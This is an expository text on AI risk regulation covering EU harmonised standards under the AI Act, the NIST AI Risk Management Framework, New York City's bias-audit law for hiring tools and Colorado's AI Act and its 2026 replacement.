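Words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" make the law flexible, but harmonised standards are meant to give engineers the more definite requirements they need. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies explains that a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. An authority can still challenge the system, but it has to show what is wrong with it. Providers may prove compliance in another way, but this will usually cost more and leave them less certain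 of the result.

By December 2026 one such standard, EN 18286 on quality management, was in force. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June and published it in July, but a standard creates the legal presumption only after the Commission has reviewed it and referred to it in the EU's Official Journal. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, EN 18286 took effect in this way on 14 October.

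EN 18286 concerns Article 17, so it helps a company to organise its work but doesn't determine whether the result is good enough. The loan company could have excellent procedures for measuring bias, follow them faithfully and still sell a biased program. The standards that apply more directly to the product are less advanced. In May 2026, three of them went out as drafts for national standards bodies to comment on: CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) on cybersecurity and CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) on logging.

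The 2026 amendments also require the Commission to request standards that cover the Act and other product laws together. A medical device maker could then follow one set of standards instead of two.

### Whether private bodies should write the standards

CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about their AI work to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the drafting and that the public couldn't find out whom the experts worked for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings, and to ensure a better balance of interests. The group had already asked the Commission for affiliations and minutes, but the Commission said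 it didn't hold them.

The group argued that the public should be able to see how harmonised standards are written, as it can with other law. It relied on *James Elliott Construction* (2016), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that these standards are part of EU law.

In its reply, the European Commission pointed out that since 1985, EU product legislation has set the essential requirements and left technical details to standards. The Commission described standard-setting as a private, market-driven activity based on consensus, and said it has no power to interfere with the technical content. It does supervise the process. Seven of its officials observe the AI committee without a vote, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months, including on how they have involved small firms and civil society. The Commission can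 refuse to give a standard legal effect, and Parliament or a member state can object to one that already has it.

The European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a summary of the decision of 25 November 2026. Two days later, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho nevertheless asked the Commission to improve transparency around the development of EU standards for AI (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission had therefore followed the rules, but under those rules the public knows too little about who writes the standards.

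The Commission's defence is persuasive for matters such as the format of a log or a method for testing a system against attacks. Legislators know little about these, the right answer changes every few years, and experts from companies have the most experience. Civil society also plays some part. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, though this doesn't show how much influence it had.

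The defence is weaker for questions on which an expert has no special authority. Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two ethnic groups apply for loans, and that 800 in group A and 600 in group B would repay. The program approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups. The results differ all the same:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, and approved | 720 | 540 |
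| Would not repay, but approved | 40 | 80 |
| Share of applicants approved | 76% | 62% |
| Share of approved borrowers who default | 5.3% | 12.9% |

The program is fair if fairness means equal error rates, but not if it means equal approval rates. A bank might prefer equal default rates, which would mean being stricter with group B and rejecting more group B applicants who would have repaid. Statistics can show that the program can't meet all three definitions when the groups repay at different rates, but not which definition to choose. A committee that writes one of them into a standard or sets a maximum gap is deciding who gets loans.

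The Commission's description of its role doesn't resolve this. It plans to check whether each standard offers the level of protection that the Act guarantees, but it considers the technical content the standards bodies' responsibility. If a standard sets a maximum gap in loan approvals, that maximum is both the technical content and the level of protection, so the Commission can't check the protection without forming a view on the content.

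The most practical approach is to divide the work. Standards bodies can specify how to measure error rates, how many people a test needs and how to report the results. The Commission, which answers to Parliament, can then decide which differences are too large for which uses, and explain why. Article 41 already lets it adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, under certain conditions when suitable standards are missing. A provider may depart from them only if it can justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Setting limits would be slow, since a sensible limit for credit may make no sense for exam marking. The Commission would also be lobbied as much as the committees are, though the lobbying would be easier to see.

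In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforming the whole standards system. The changes should make the system faster and give smaller companies more say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Having more small companies on a committee would make large ones less dominant, but small companies also sell scoring software, and their interests differ from those of the people it scores.

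## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The United States has no federal law like the EU AI Act. Its main federal text on AI risk is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards. NIST does not regulate companies, so it can't inspect an organisation that claims to follow the framework or fine one that ignores it. But the framework applies to more systems than the Act's high-risk rules, because NIST wrote it for any AI system in any sector.

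### A request from Congress

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes the framework as a voluntary resource for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI.

NIST drafted the text in public. It issued a request for information, published a concept paper and two drafts for comment, and held three workshops. According to NIST's online overview, *AI Risk Management Framework*, the work took 18 months and more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed. NIST put the comments it received on its website, so anyone can look up what a particular company asked for. By contrast, Corporate Europe Observatory could not get the affiliations of the experts who draft the European standards.

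With so many contributors, the framework was unlikely to contain strict limits, and NIST had no power to impose any. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023 and called it a living document. A minor revision would be numbered 1.1, and a major one 2.0. NIST also promised a formal review, with outside comments, no later than 2028.

### Risk and three groups of harm

NIST defines risk in the usual way, by the probability of an event and the size of its consequences, but counts good consequences as well as bad. It therefore wants organisations to look for ways to increase benefits and reduce harms.

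Suppose a hospital clinic buys a program that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. The clinic gives each of those patients' slots to a second patient as well, so that doctors aren't left idle. If both patients turn up, one of them has to wait:

expected waiting time = double-booked slots × share in which both patients come × length of the wait

Suppose the clinic double-books 1,000 slots a month, both patients show up for 40% of them, and one of the two then has to wait 30 minutes. Patients would wait 200 hours a month. Suppose one in 400 of those who have to wait gives up and goes home with a serious illness that a doctor would have found, which would happen about once a month. The clinic has an estimate for each risk, but NIST's definition does not include a way to compare 200 hours of waiting with one missed diagnosis.

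NIST sorts possible harms into three groups, according to who or what suffers them:

| Harm to | NIST's examples | The clinic's program |
|---|---|---|
| People | Loss of rights, safety or economic opportunity; discrimination against a group; damage to democratic participation | Patients from a district with poor buses wait longer than others |
| Organisations | Lost money, security breaches, a damaged reputation | The clinic loses patients to a competitor |
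| Ecosystems | Damage to the financial system, supply chains or natural resources | Many hospitals use the same program, and it fails in all of them on one day |

Unlike the matrix in Singapore's 2020 framework, NIST's list includes harm to groups and to society, so a clinic using it has a reason to add up thousands of short waits. The list also covers both the clinic's reputation and its patients' safety, as expected of a text rooted in enterprise risk management. NIST doesn't rank the clinic's interests against its patients', though they can conflict. Double-booking, for example, saves the clinic money but makes patients wait longer.

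### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST describes trustworthy AI through seven characteristics:

- Valid and reliable: the system does the job it is meant for, and keeps doing it under the expected conditions.
- Safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it resists attacks and recovers from unexpected events.
- Accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system, and somebody answers for its results.
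- Explainable and interpretable: people can find out how the system works and what its output means in context.
- Privacy-enhanced: it protects people's control over their personal information.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed.

In the framework, validity and reliability are the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. A program meant to predict missed appointments at a clinic is useless if it can't do so, however well it protects privacy. Accountability and transparency affect all the other characteristics, because an outsider can hardly judge whether an opaque system is fair or safe.

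The characteristics can also conflict. NIST gives the example of methods that protect privacy but make a system less accurate when data are scarce, which can affect decisions about fairness. The clinic might remove addresses to protect patients' privacy and then be unable to see that patients in one district wait longer. According to NIST, analysis can identify and measure such a trade-off, but the choice depends on the values at stake. An organisation should make that choice openly and be able to justify it. This is sound advice, though it doesn't help the clinic's managers if they disagree about the values.

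### The risks that NIST found hard to measure

NIST's first full draft, from March 2022, sorted the characteristics differently. The draft classed accuracy, reliability, robustness and security as "technical" characteristics, which developers control directly and can measure with standard tests. Explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and the management of bias were "socio-technical", because they depend on how people use and perceive a system. NIST wrote that these needed much human judgement and that no automated process could measure them yet. It listed fairness, accountability and transparency separately, as guiding principles.

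Safety is among the characteristics that are hard to measure, even though engineers routinely test parts such as brakes, because it can depend on people as well as technology. The danger from Uber's test car in Tempe depended on a bored operator and a staffing decision as well as on software, and a test of the software alone would have missed both.

NIST dropped the split from the final version, which treats every characteristic as socio-technical. There is a good argument for this, since even accuracy depends on the setting. The clinic's program may be accurate on the developer's records and much less accurate in a town where patients rely on one bus route. But the change also removed the draft's useful warning that the risks people worry about most were the ones without a standard test.

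Much of that warning survives in NIST's list of measurement problems. Several of them would affect the clinic:

- The developer may measure risk differently from the clinic, or not disclose how it measured it.
- Results from a laboratory may not hold in a real waiting room.
- The clinic needs a human baseline. Its clerks may already double-book patients on a hunch, and the program could be fairer than they are or less fair.
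- A metric can be too simple, or staff can game it. If the clinic tracks only the average wait, it can improve the figure by making a few people wait much longer.
- The people harmed may not be users. The clerk uses the program, but the patient waits.

NIST adds that a failure to measure a risk doesn't mean the risk is either high or low. Measurement methods are still developing. In the autumn of 2026, NIST was asking for public comments on TEVV-Athlon, a new framework for evaluating AI systems. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

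### Govern and Map

The practical half of the framework consists of four functions. Govern sets up responsibilities and a culture of risk management, Map identifies the risks of a particular system, Measure assesses them and Manage deals with them. NIST's *AI RMF Core* divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 numbered outcomes. NIST lets organisations choose the outcomes that suit their needs and resources rather than treat them as a checklist. A separate online Playbook suggests actions for achieving the outcomes.

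Govern applies to the whole organisation. Under Govern 1.6, the organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems, so that a hospital, for example, knows what software each department has bought. Govern 1.7 covers the safe retirement of old systems. Govern 2.3 makes executives responsible for "decisions about risks associated with AI system development and deployment", so if double-booking goes wrong, the clinic's managers can't simply blame the clerk who followed the program's advice.

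Map begins with a system's purpose and setting. Outcome 2.3 covers training data as part of a broader requirement of scientific integrity. The organisation documents how it collected and selected the data, including their "availability, representativeness, suitability", and checks that the data measure what they are supposed to measure. The clinic's records might count a patient as absent when the appointment letter went to an old address. A program trained on those records would partly predict who had moved recently and would double-book tenants more often than homeowners. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had the same kind of fault, because it used cost as a stand-in for illness.

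Under Map 5.1, the organisation documents the "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact", good or bad. It can draw on earlier uses of similar systems, public reports of incidents and comments from people outside the development team. A new kind of system may have few earlier uses to learn from, so the estimate will be partly a guess. By the end of Map, the organisation should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

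### Measure and Manage

Under Measure 1.1, organisations should start by measuring the most significant risks and document those they "will not – or cannot" measure. Documenting these gaps is one of the framework's better ideas because it lets later readers see what nobody checked, such as whether patients who had waited for hours came back for their next appointment.

Under Measure 2.11, the outcome on bias, an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. A clinic that finds a 20-minute gap between two districts and records it has fully achieved this outcome. An organisation can meet most of the thirteen outcomes on trustworthy characteristics in the same way, by examining something and recording what it found. Safety is an exception, because under Measure 2.6 the organisation has to demonstrate that the system is safe and that its remaining risk does not exceed the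 organisation's tolerance.

Another outcome, Measure 1.3, calls for regular assessments by independent experts or by internal experts who did not build the system. Measure 3.3 calls for a way for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal against results. If the clinic had told patients about this process, they could use it to complain about double-booking.

In the Manage function, the organisation decides what to do about the 20-minute gap. It ranks its risks by impact, likelihood and available resources, then chooses a response to the most important ones. NIST names four responses: mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting a risk. Transferring a risk usually means taking out insurance or signing a contract that makes somebody else pay, which may protect the clinic's budget but doesn't shorten the patients' wait.

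Under Manage 2.1, an organisation should consider "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods". For the clinic, a text message the day before might prevent most of the missed appointments without double-booking anyone. Article 9 of the EU AI Act has no such step, but Singapore's framework similarly advises organisations to consider doing without AI. The step would be more useful earlier, because a company has usually paid for the software by the time it reaches Manage. However, NIST allows the functions to be carried out in any order and also mentions the need for an AI solution under Map.

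Under Manage 2.4, someone must have the means and responsibility to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. The clinic could return to ordinary booking within a day. Switching off is harder for an organisation that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work, so its ability to do so depends on staffing decisions that managers make long before the system fails.

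### No limit on acceptable risk

Several of these outcomes refer to an organisation's risk tolerance, which NIST defines as its readiness to bear a risk to achieve its objectives. NIST does not prescribe a level of tolerance. Organisations should follow any limits in law or sector rules, and where there are none they "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves.

Two clinics could therefore buy the same program, find the same 20-minute gap and respond differently. A clinic that tolerates a five-minute gap would stop double-booking, while one that tolerates half an hour would continue. Both would have followed the framework, and neither a patient nor NIST could point to an outcome that the second clinic failed to achieve. The stricter wording on safety does not prevent this, because an organisation whose system exceeds its tolerance can raise the tolerance.

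The definition fits risks to the organisation itself better than risks to other people. A bank that makes a risky investment with its own money bears the risk, but the clinic's managers decide how much risk their patients will bear. Although NIST recognises that remaining risks fall on users and affected communities, Manage 1.4 has the organisation document only the risks to end users and to companies further down the supply chain, which leaves out patients. Manage 4.3 provides for telling affected communities about incidents and errors, but only after they happen.

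NIST had reasons for not setting a tolerable level of risk. A limit suited to a surgical robot would not make sense for software that recommends songs, and a framework covering every sector would need hundreds of limits. NIST also has no power to regulate, so it is poorly placed to decide how many missed diagnoses a hospital may accept. It acknowledges that where people can't yet settle how much risk is tolerable, a risk management framework may not be "readily applicable".

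The NIST framework works best where someone else has already set a limit on risk, as regulators have for aircraft and medical devices. It gives the least protection where AI is new and no limit exists. A law can fill this gap by adding a required result to NIST's process. The EU AI Act also leaves the first judgement to the company, but an authority can overrule it.

NIST says that when an AI system "presents unacceptable negative risk levels", such as when severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or a risk is catastrophic, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. This is the most precautionary sentence in the framework, but the organisation still decides what is unacceptable.

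### Profiles for generative AI and critical infrastructure

NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies and sectors through profiles, which select and explain the outcomes that matter most for each. It released a profile for generative AI on 26 July 2024. According to the programme's main web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, this profile helps organisations identify the risks unique to generative AI and proposes actions they can choose from based on their goals and priorities.

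The profile covers twelve risks, including confabulation (NIST's word for confidently stated false content), easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons, leaks of personal data, and abusive images. NIST ties each proposed action to a numbered outcome of the main framework, so a company that already uses the framework can add the actions to its existing process.

Any method that starts by mapping a system's purpose is hard to apply to a general chatbot. The clinic's program has one purpose, while a chatbot on the hospital's website might explain an appointment letter to one patient and tell another how many tablets to take. The hospital can narrow the chatbot's use and then estimate how likely a false answer is within that use, but the company that made the underlying model can't do this for every customer. The profile also dates from when most generative AI produced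 text and images for people to read or view. Singapore has since written separate guidance for agents that act by themselves.

The next profile will cover critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies. NIST published a plan for it on 7 April 2026. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) lists what operators need from AI, and these requirements are stricter than those of an ordinary office. A system should be deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input. It should also fail safely and degrade gracefully, losing functions step by step instead of collapsing.

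A water company might use AI to adjust its pumps. If a sensor started giving false readings, a system that degraded gracefully would alert the staff and fall back on fixed settings, which would keep the water running, though at a higher cost. Many current AI models aren't deterministic, which may be why some of the note's examples surround the AI with simpler technology. One is an autonomous robot with a deterministic controller that takes over in an emergency. Others include agents that respond to cyber-attacks within tested limits, and plant monitoring that detects when conditions move outside the system's verified range.

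Sheh and Stanley also want the profile to help operators tell their suppliers what they require. This could matter more than the advice on technology, because a small water company is unlikely to be able to examine a model itself but can put a requirement in a contract if it knows what to ask for. They also list old equipment as a problem, since a pump may have been running for thirty years before anybody connects it to AI.

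The note is only a plan so far and contains no outcomes that an operator could follow. NIST's accompanying web page, *Concept Note*, invites operators and suppliers to join a mailing list and an online discussion group while NIST writes the profile.

### The revision ordered in 2025

In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", in NIST's summary. In the same plan, it demanded that AI sold to the government reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas", according to *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

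Deleting only the explicit references would change fewer of the 72 outcomes than the order suggests. The words "misinformation" and "climate change" don't appear in any of them. The clearest target is the category Govern 3, which prioritizes "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in managing risks. Its first outcome is that a diverse team informs decisions, and Map 1.2 includes demographic diversity among the people who study a system's setting.

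NIST could also read the order broadly. Measure 2.12 doesn't mention the climate, but it covers a related subject, the environmental impact of training and running models. The order doesn't name Measure 2.11, on bias, but an official who regards any comparison between groups as a matter of equity might want to weaken it. A broad reading could change more of the 2024 profile, because its twelve risks include information integrity and environmental impacts. As NIST summarises it, the order concerns version 1.0 of the framework and does not mention the profile.

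Losing the advice on diverse teams would do some practical harm. A manager who drives to work may not think of the bus timetable when the program double-books patients from one district, but a colleague who takes that bus probably would. The clinic could learn the same thing from its patients, since Govern 5.1 and Map 5.2 call for comments from outside the team. Measure 2.11 matters more, because without a comparison between groups nobody would know how large the gap between them was. Changing voluntary guidance does not alter discrimination law, and an organisation that prefers version 1.0 can keep using it.

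NIST (2026) still listed the revision among its tasks in a March presentation. On its web pages, it described version 1.0 as under revision in June and August. At the end of September, its AI programme page had no announcement of a new version.

Some websites have reported new versions prematurely. The title of *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026) names a new version, but the article describes the revision as under way. CallSphere's *NIST AI RMF 2.0 update* reports a draft version 2.0 dated 8 April 2026, with a profile for AI agents and a comparison with the EU AI Act. NIST's own pages show no such draft. NIST had published the critical infrastructure note the day before, so the article may be a garbled account of it. Companies should check with NIST which version is current, especially before promising in a contract to follow "the latest" one.

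The revised text may also use different terminology. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though the change does not affect existing legal definitions for now. NIST has begun to make the replacement, but its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated the day after the order, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

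Congress may also change NIST's instructions. In January 2026, a House subcommittee held a hearing to prepare for renewing the 2020 act behind the framework, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). Instructions in a new act would be harder for a later president to reverse than those in an action plan.

### Adoption and effect

NIST published the framework before anyone could know whether it worked, and left the evaluation of results for later. Version 1.0 has a short chapter on effectiveness, which lists benefits that NIST expects users to see, such as better processes and clearer decisions about whether to deploy a system. These benefits concern an organisation's conduct more than the number of people its systems harm.

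NIST collects examples of how organisations use the framework. These examples can show a newcomer how to begin, but they have the same weakness as Singapore's volunteered case studies.

The number of organisations that use the NIST framework is a poor measure of how much of it they apply, because NIST lets users choose among its 72 outcomes. A bank that applies 70 of them and a start-up that has written one policy can both truthfully say that they use the framework. A more informative count would require checking which outcomes each organisation has achieved against its records, which are usually private.

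To test whether the framework reduces harm, a researcher could compare waiting times by district in clinics that adopted it and in similar clinics that did not, before and after adoption. Similar clinics would be hard to find, because those that adopt a voluntary framework probably cared about fair waiting times already, and their patients might have done better even without it. State laws that refer to the framework could make the comparison easier, because they give less careful companies a reason to adopt it too.

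## American rules that made similar duties binding

The NIST framework is voluntary, and the EU's duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027. New York City and Colorado adopted binding rules that were due to apply sooner. The city has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024, then replaced it in 2026 without ever enforcing it.

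### Who needs a bias audit in New York

New York's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or screen people for jobs and promotions. According to the *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), employers and employment agencies may use such a tool only if they ensure that it has had a bias audit and give the required notices. DCWP's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) explains that the audit must have been done within the year before the tool is used. The auditor must be independent, with no financial stake in the company or the result.

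The duty falls on the employer, although most employers lease their tools from software companies. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not developers based elsewhere, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law. In the EU's terms, the law regulates deployers, not providers. An employer therefore has to arrange an audit of the software even though neither it nor its auditor can usually see the code or training data.

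The auditor compares how the tool treats men and women, different racial and ethnic groups, and combinations such as Black women or Hispanic men. The main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates whom the tool moves forward. An impact ratio of 0.75 means that a group's selection rate is three-quarters of the rate for the most successful group. If the tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

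American employment lawyers usually compare the ratio with 0.8. Under this "four-fifths rule", a lower ratio suggests possible discrimination but doesn't prove it by itself. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.4 if it publishes the result and tells candidates about the tool. The employer might still lose a discrimination case under other laws.

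Employers must post a summary of the audit on their websites, including the selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios. The city keeps no central register. Candidates can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer usually doesn't have to offer one. They have no right to sue under this law. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The law relies on publicity, much as NEPA does. Applicants are supposed to avoid employers with biased tools, which gives employers a reason to buy fairer ones. This can work only if applicants find and understand the audits and the audits measure the right things.

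*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer may exclude some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as it discloses the choice. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of the audit firm Eticas.ai, also identifies problems with the reliability of the data and with the demographic groups that audits include.

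The audit required by Local Law 144 doesn't cover age or disability. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on discrimination at work, settled its first case about a biased hiring algorithm. The software had automatically rejected older applicants, which the audit wouldn't have tested for.

### A search for audits at 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, researchers recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job applicant would. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list of those that had recently hired Cornell graduates and the country's top 100 internship providers, after removing companies far from New York. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to half an hour on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students'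 findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

| | Employers | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The missing audits don't prove that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use a hiring tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have hidden a bad result, or posted a good one where the students couldn't find it. Employers may also send the notice by email or post, and the students couldn't have received one because they didn't apply for jobs. Only some of these explanations involve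 a violation, and an outsider can't tell which applies, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

Much of the uncertainty comes from the city's definition of a covered tool. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two employers use the same program to score applicants. One gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview and a test 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score and an interview 50% each, so it doesn't need one, even though it gives the score more weight than the first employer does. Each employer decides for itself how to describe its process. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

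The published results look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, however, auditors said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fell below that level. Several also had clients that paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. The researchers found one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but they couldn't establish why.

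Selective publication is the most likely explanation for these results, and employers would have a rational motive for it. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination case. Posting nothing risks a fine of up to $547,500 a year, at the maximum daily rate for one violation, but a discrimination case can cost far more. A legal minimum ratio would not remove this incentive, since employers could still withhold failing results. Requiring auditors to send every result to the city would work better.

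The audits that did appear were of limited use to applicants. Most were tables in a PDF with little explanation, and the students had trouble telling them apart from diversity statements and privacy notices. City rules also let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because a ratio based on a few people is unreliable. Employers omitted 20% of the impact ratios under this rule, most of them for Indigenous groups.

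The study dates from the law's first five months, and the employers it sampled tended to hire graduates for professional jobs. Warehouses or restaurant chains might have behaved differently. But the main finding doesn't depend on the sample. As long as employers decide privately whether the law covers them, nobody can calculate what share of them break it, however many websites they search.

### The State Comptroller's audit

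DCWP enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them can't complain about it, and the researchers knew of no complaints to the department when they published their study.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of DCWP's work between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explains that the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The Cornell students had the same problem, which DCWP was supposed to solve.

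RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas DCWP had found one. Given this difference, DCWP was probably not looking very hard. The figures are weaker evidence about employers, because the violations were unproven and 32 companies are too few to estimate a rate for the whole city.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCWP committed to adopting most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city still lacks basic facts about the hiring tools, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how they and other algorithms affect employees.

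New York's experience is a poor guide to how well the EU AI Act will work. The city's law gives DCWP no power to demand an employer's internal records, whereas EU authorities can demand a provider's documentation and test results. The Act also requires providers to fix problems as well as measure them. Both laws share a weakness, however, in letting companies classify their own systems. The Act allows this through the Article 6(3) exemption, but requires registration and a written assessment, which at least give authorities a starting point for checking the classification.

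### What Colorado's 2024 Act required

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024. It was the first comprehensive state law on AI in the United States and the closest American equivalent to the EU's high-risk rules. It covered AI that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education and health care.

Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. This standard comes from negligence law and means doing what a careful company would have done in the same position. A landlord whose screening software disadvantaged one group would not automatically have broken the law, but probably would have if they had found the problem and ignored it. By contrast, Local Law 144 lets an employer measure a gap, publish it and do nothing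 more.

The Act also required deployers to run a risk management programme and to complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial change to the system. The assessment covered the system's purpose, data and performance, the risk of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce it. Deployers didn't have to publish the assessment, but the state attorney general could demand to see it. A deployer that met these and the Act's other requirements gained a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning a court would assume it had been careful unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

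NIST's voluntary framework gained legal force here in two ways. Deployers could base their risk programme on it, on the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or on an equivalent. A company also had a defence if it discovered a violation through its own testing, internal review or user feedback, corrected it, and otherwise followed a recognised framework such as NIST's. This gave companies a reason to find and fix problems before the attorney general found them.

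If a company had used the framework as a legal defence, a court would have had to decide how many of its optional outcomes the company must achieve to count as following it, a question NIST had been able to avoid. The Act also referred to the latest version of NIST's text, so if NIST had weakened its advice on bias in the revision the White House ordered, the defence would have changed without a vote in Colorado.

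Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. A rejected tenant couldn't sue under it, though existing discrimination law still applied.

### Why the Act never got started

Polis had signed the Act with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect in February 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that they couldn't agree on changes in their regular 2025 session. In a special session that August, they only delayed the Act to 30 June 2026. The governor then convened a working group, which proposed a narrower law in March 2026.

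On 9 April 2026 xAI, the company that develops the chatbot Grok, sued to block the Colorado Act. It argued that the law was unconstitutionally vague and violated free speech by requiring AI to produce output that matched the state's views, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side that month, while legislators were still working on the Act. In December 2025 a presidential order had set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains.

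The Justice Department argued that the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It said that making companies prevent unintended differences between racial groups or between the sexes pushes them to treat people according to race or sex. It also objected that the Act exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

This argument is stronger against some remedies than others. If a lender reduced a gap by adding points to the scores of one ethnic group, it would treat individuals differently by ethnicity. But a lender that compares its error rates across groups and then drops a question whose answers don't help predict repayment treats every applicant alike. The Act required reasonable care but didn't prescribe a remedy, so the strength of the argument would have depended largely on how companies responded. No court had ruled on the question before the legislature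 replaced the Act.

On 27 April a federal magistrate judge, Cyrus Chung, granted a request from xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general to pause the case. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the state would not enforce the law until the court had ruled on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The state also would not investigate or penalize violations that occurred up to the fourteenth day after that ruling. Polis signed the law's replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May.

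Colorado never enforced its duty to complete impact assessments, so it provides no evidence on whether making them mandatory reduces discrimination. The Act's history does show that such a duty is vulnerable to pressure after it passes and before it takes effect. Companies can see the costs in advance, while most of the people who would benefit don't know that they would. The EU postponed its own high-risk rules under similar pressure but kept their main requirements.

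### The law that replaced it

IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* notes that the new law drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. The law also doesn't protect companies for following the NIST framework. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a company must tell people when automated technology will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe it in plain language, including the technology's role. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must not simply default to the system's output.

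Rejected applicants in Colorado will receive an explanation, whereas applicants in New York have to search websites for information. Colorado's explanation will contain less than the 2024 Act required, though. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* notes that the old notice had to include the principal reasons for the decision.

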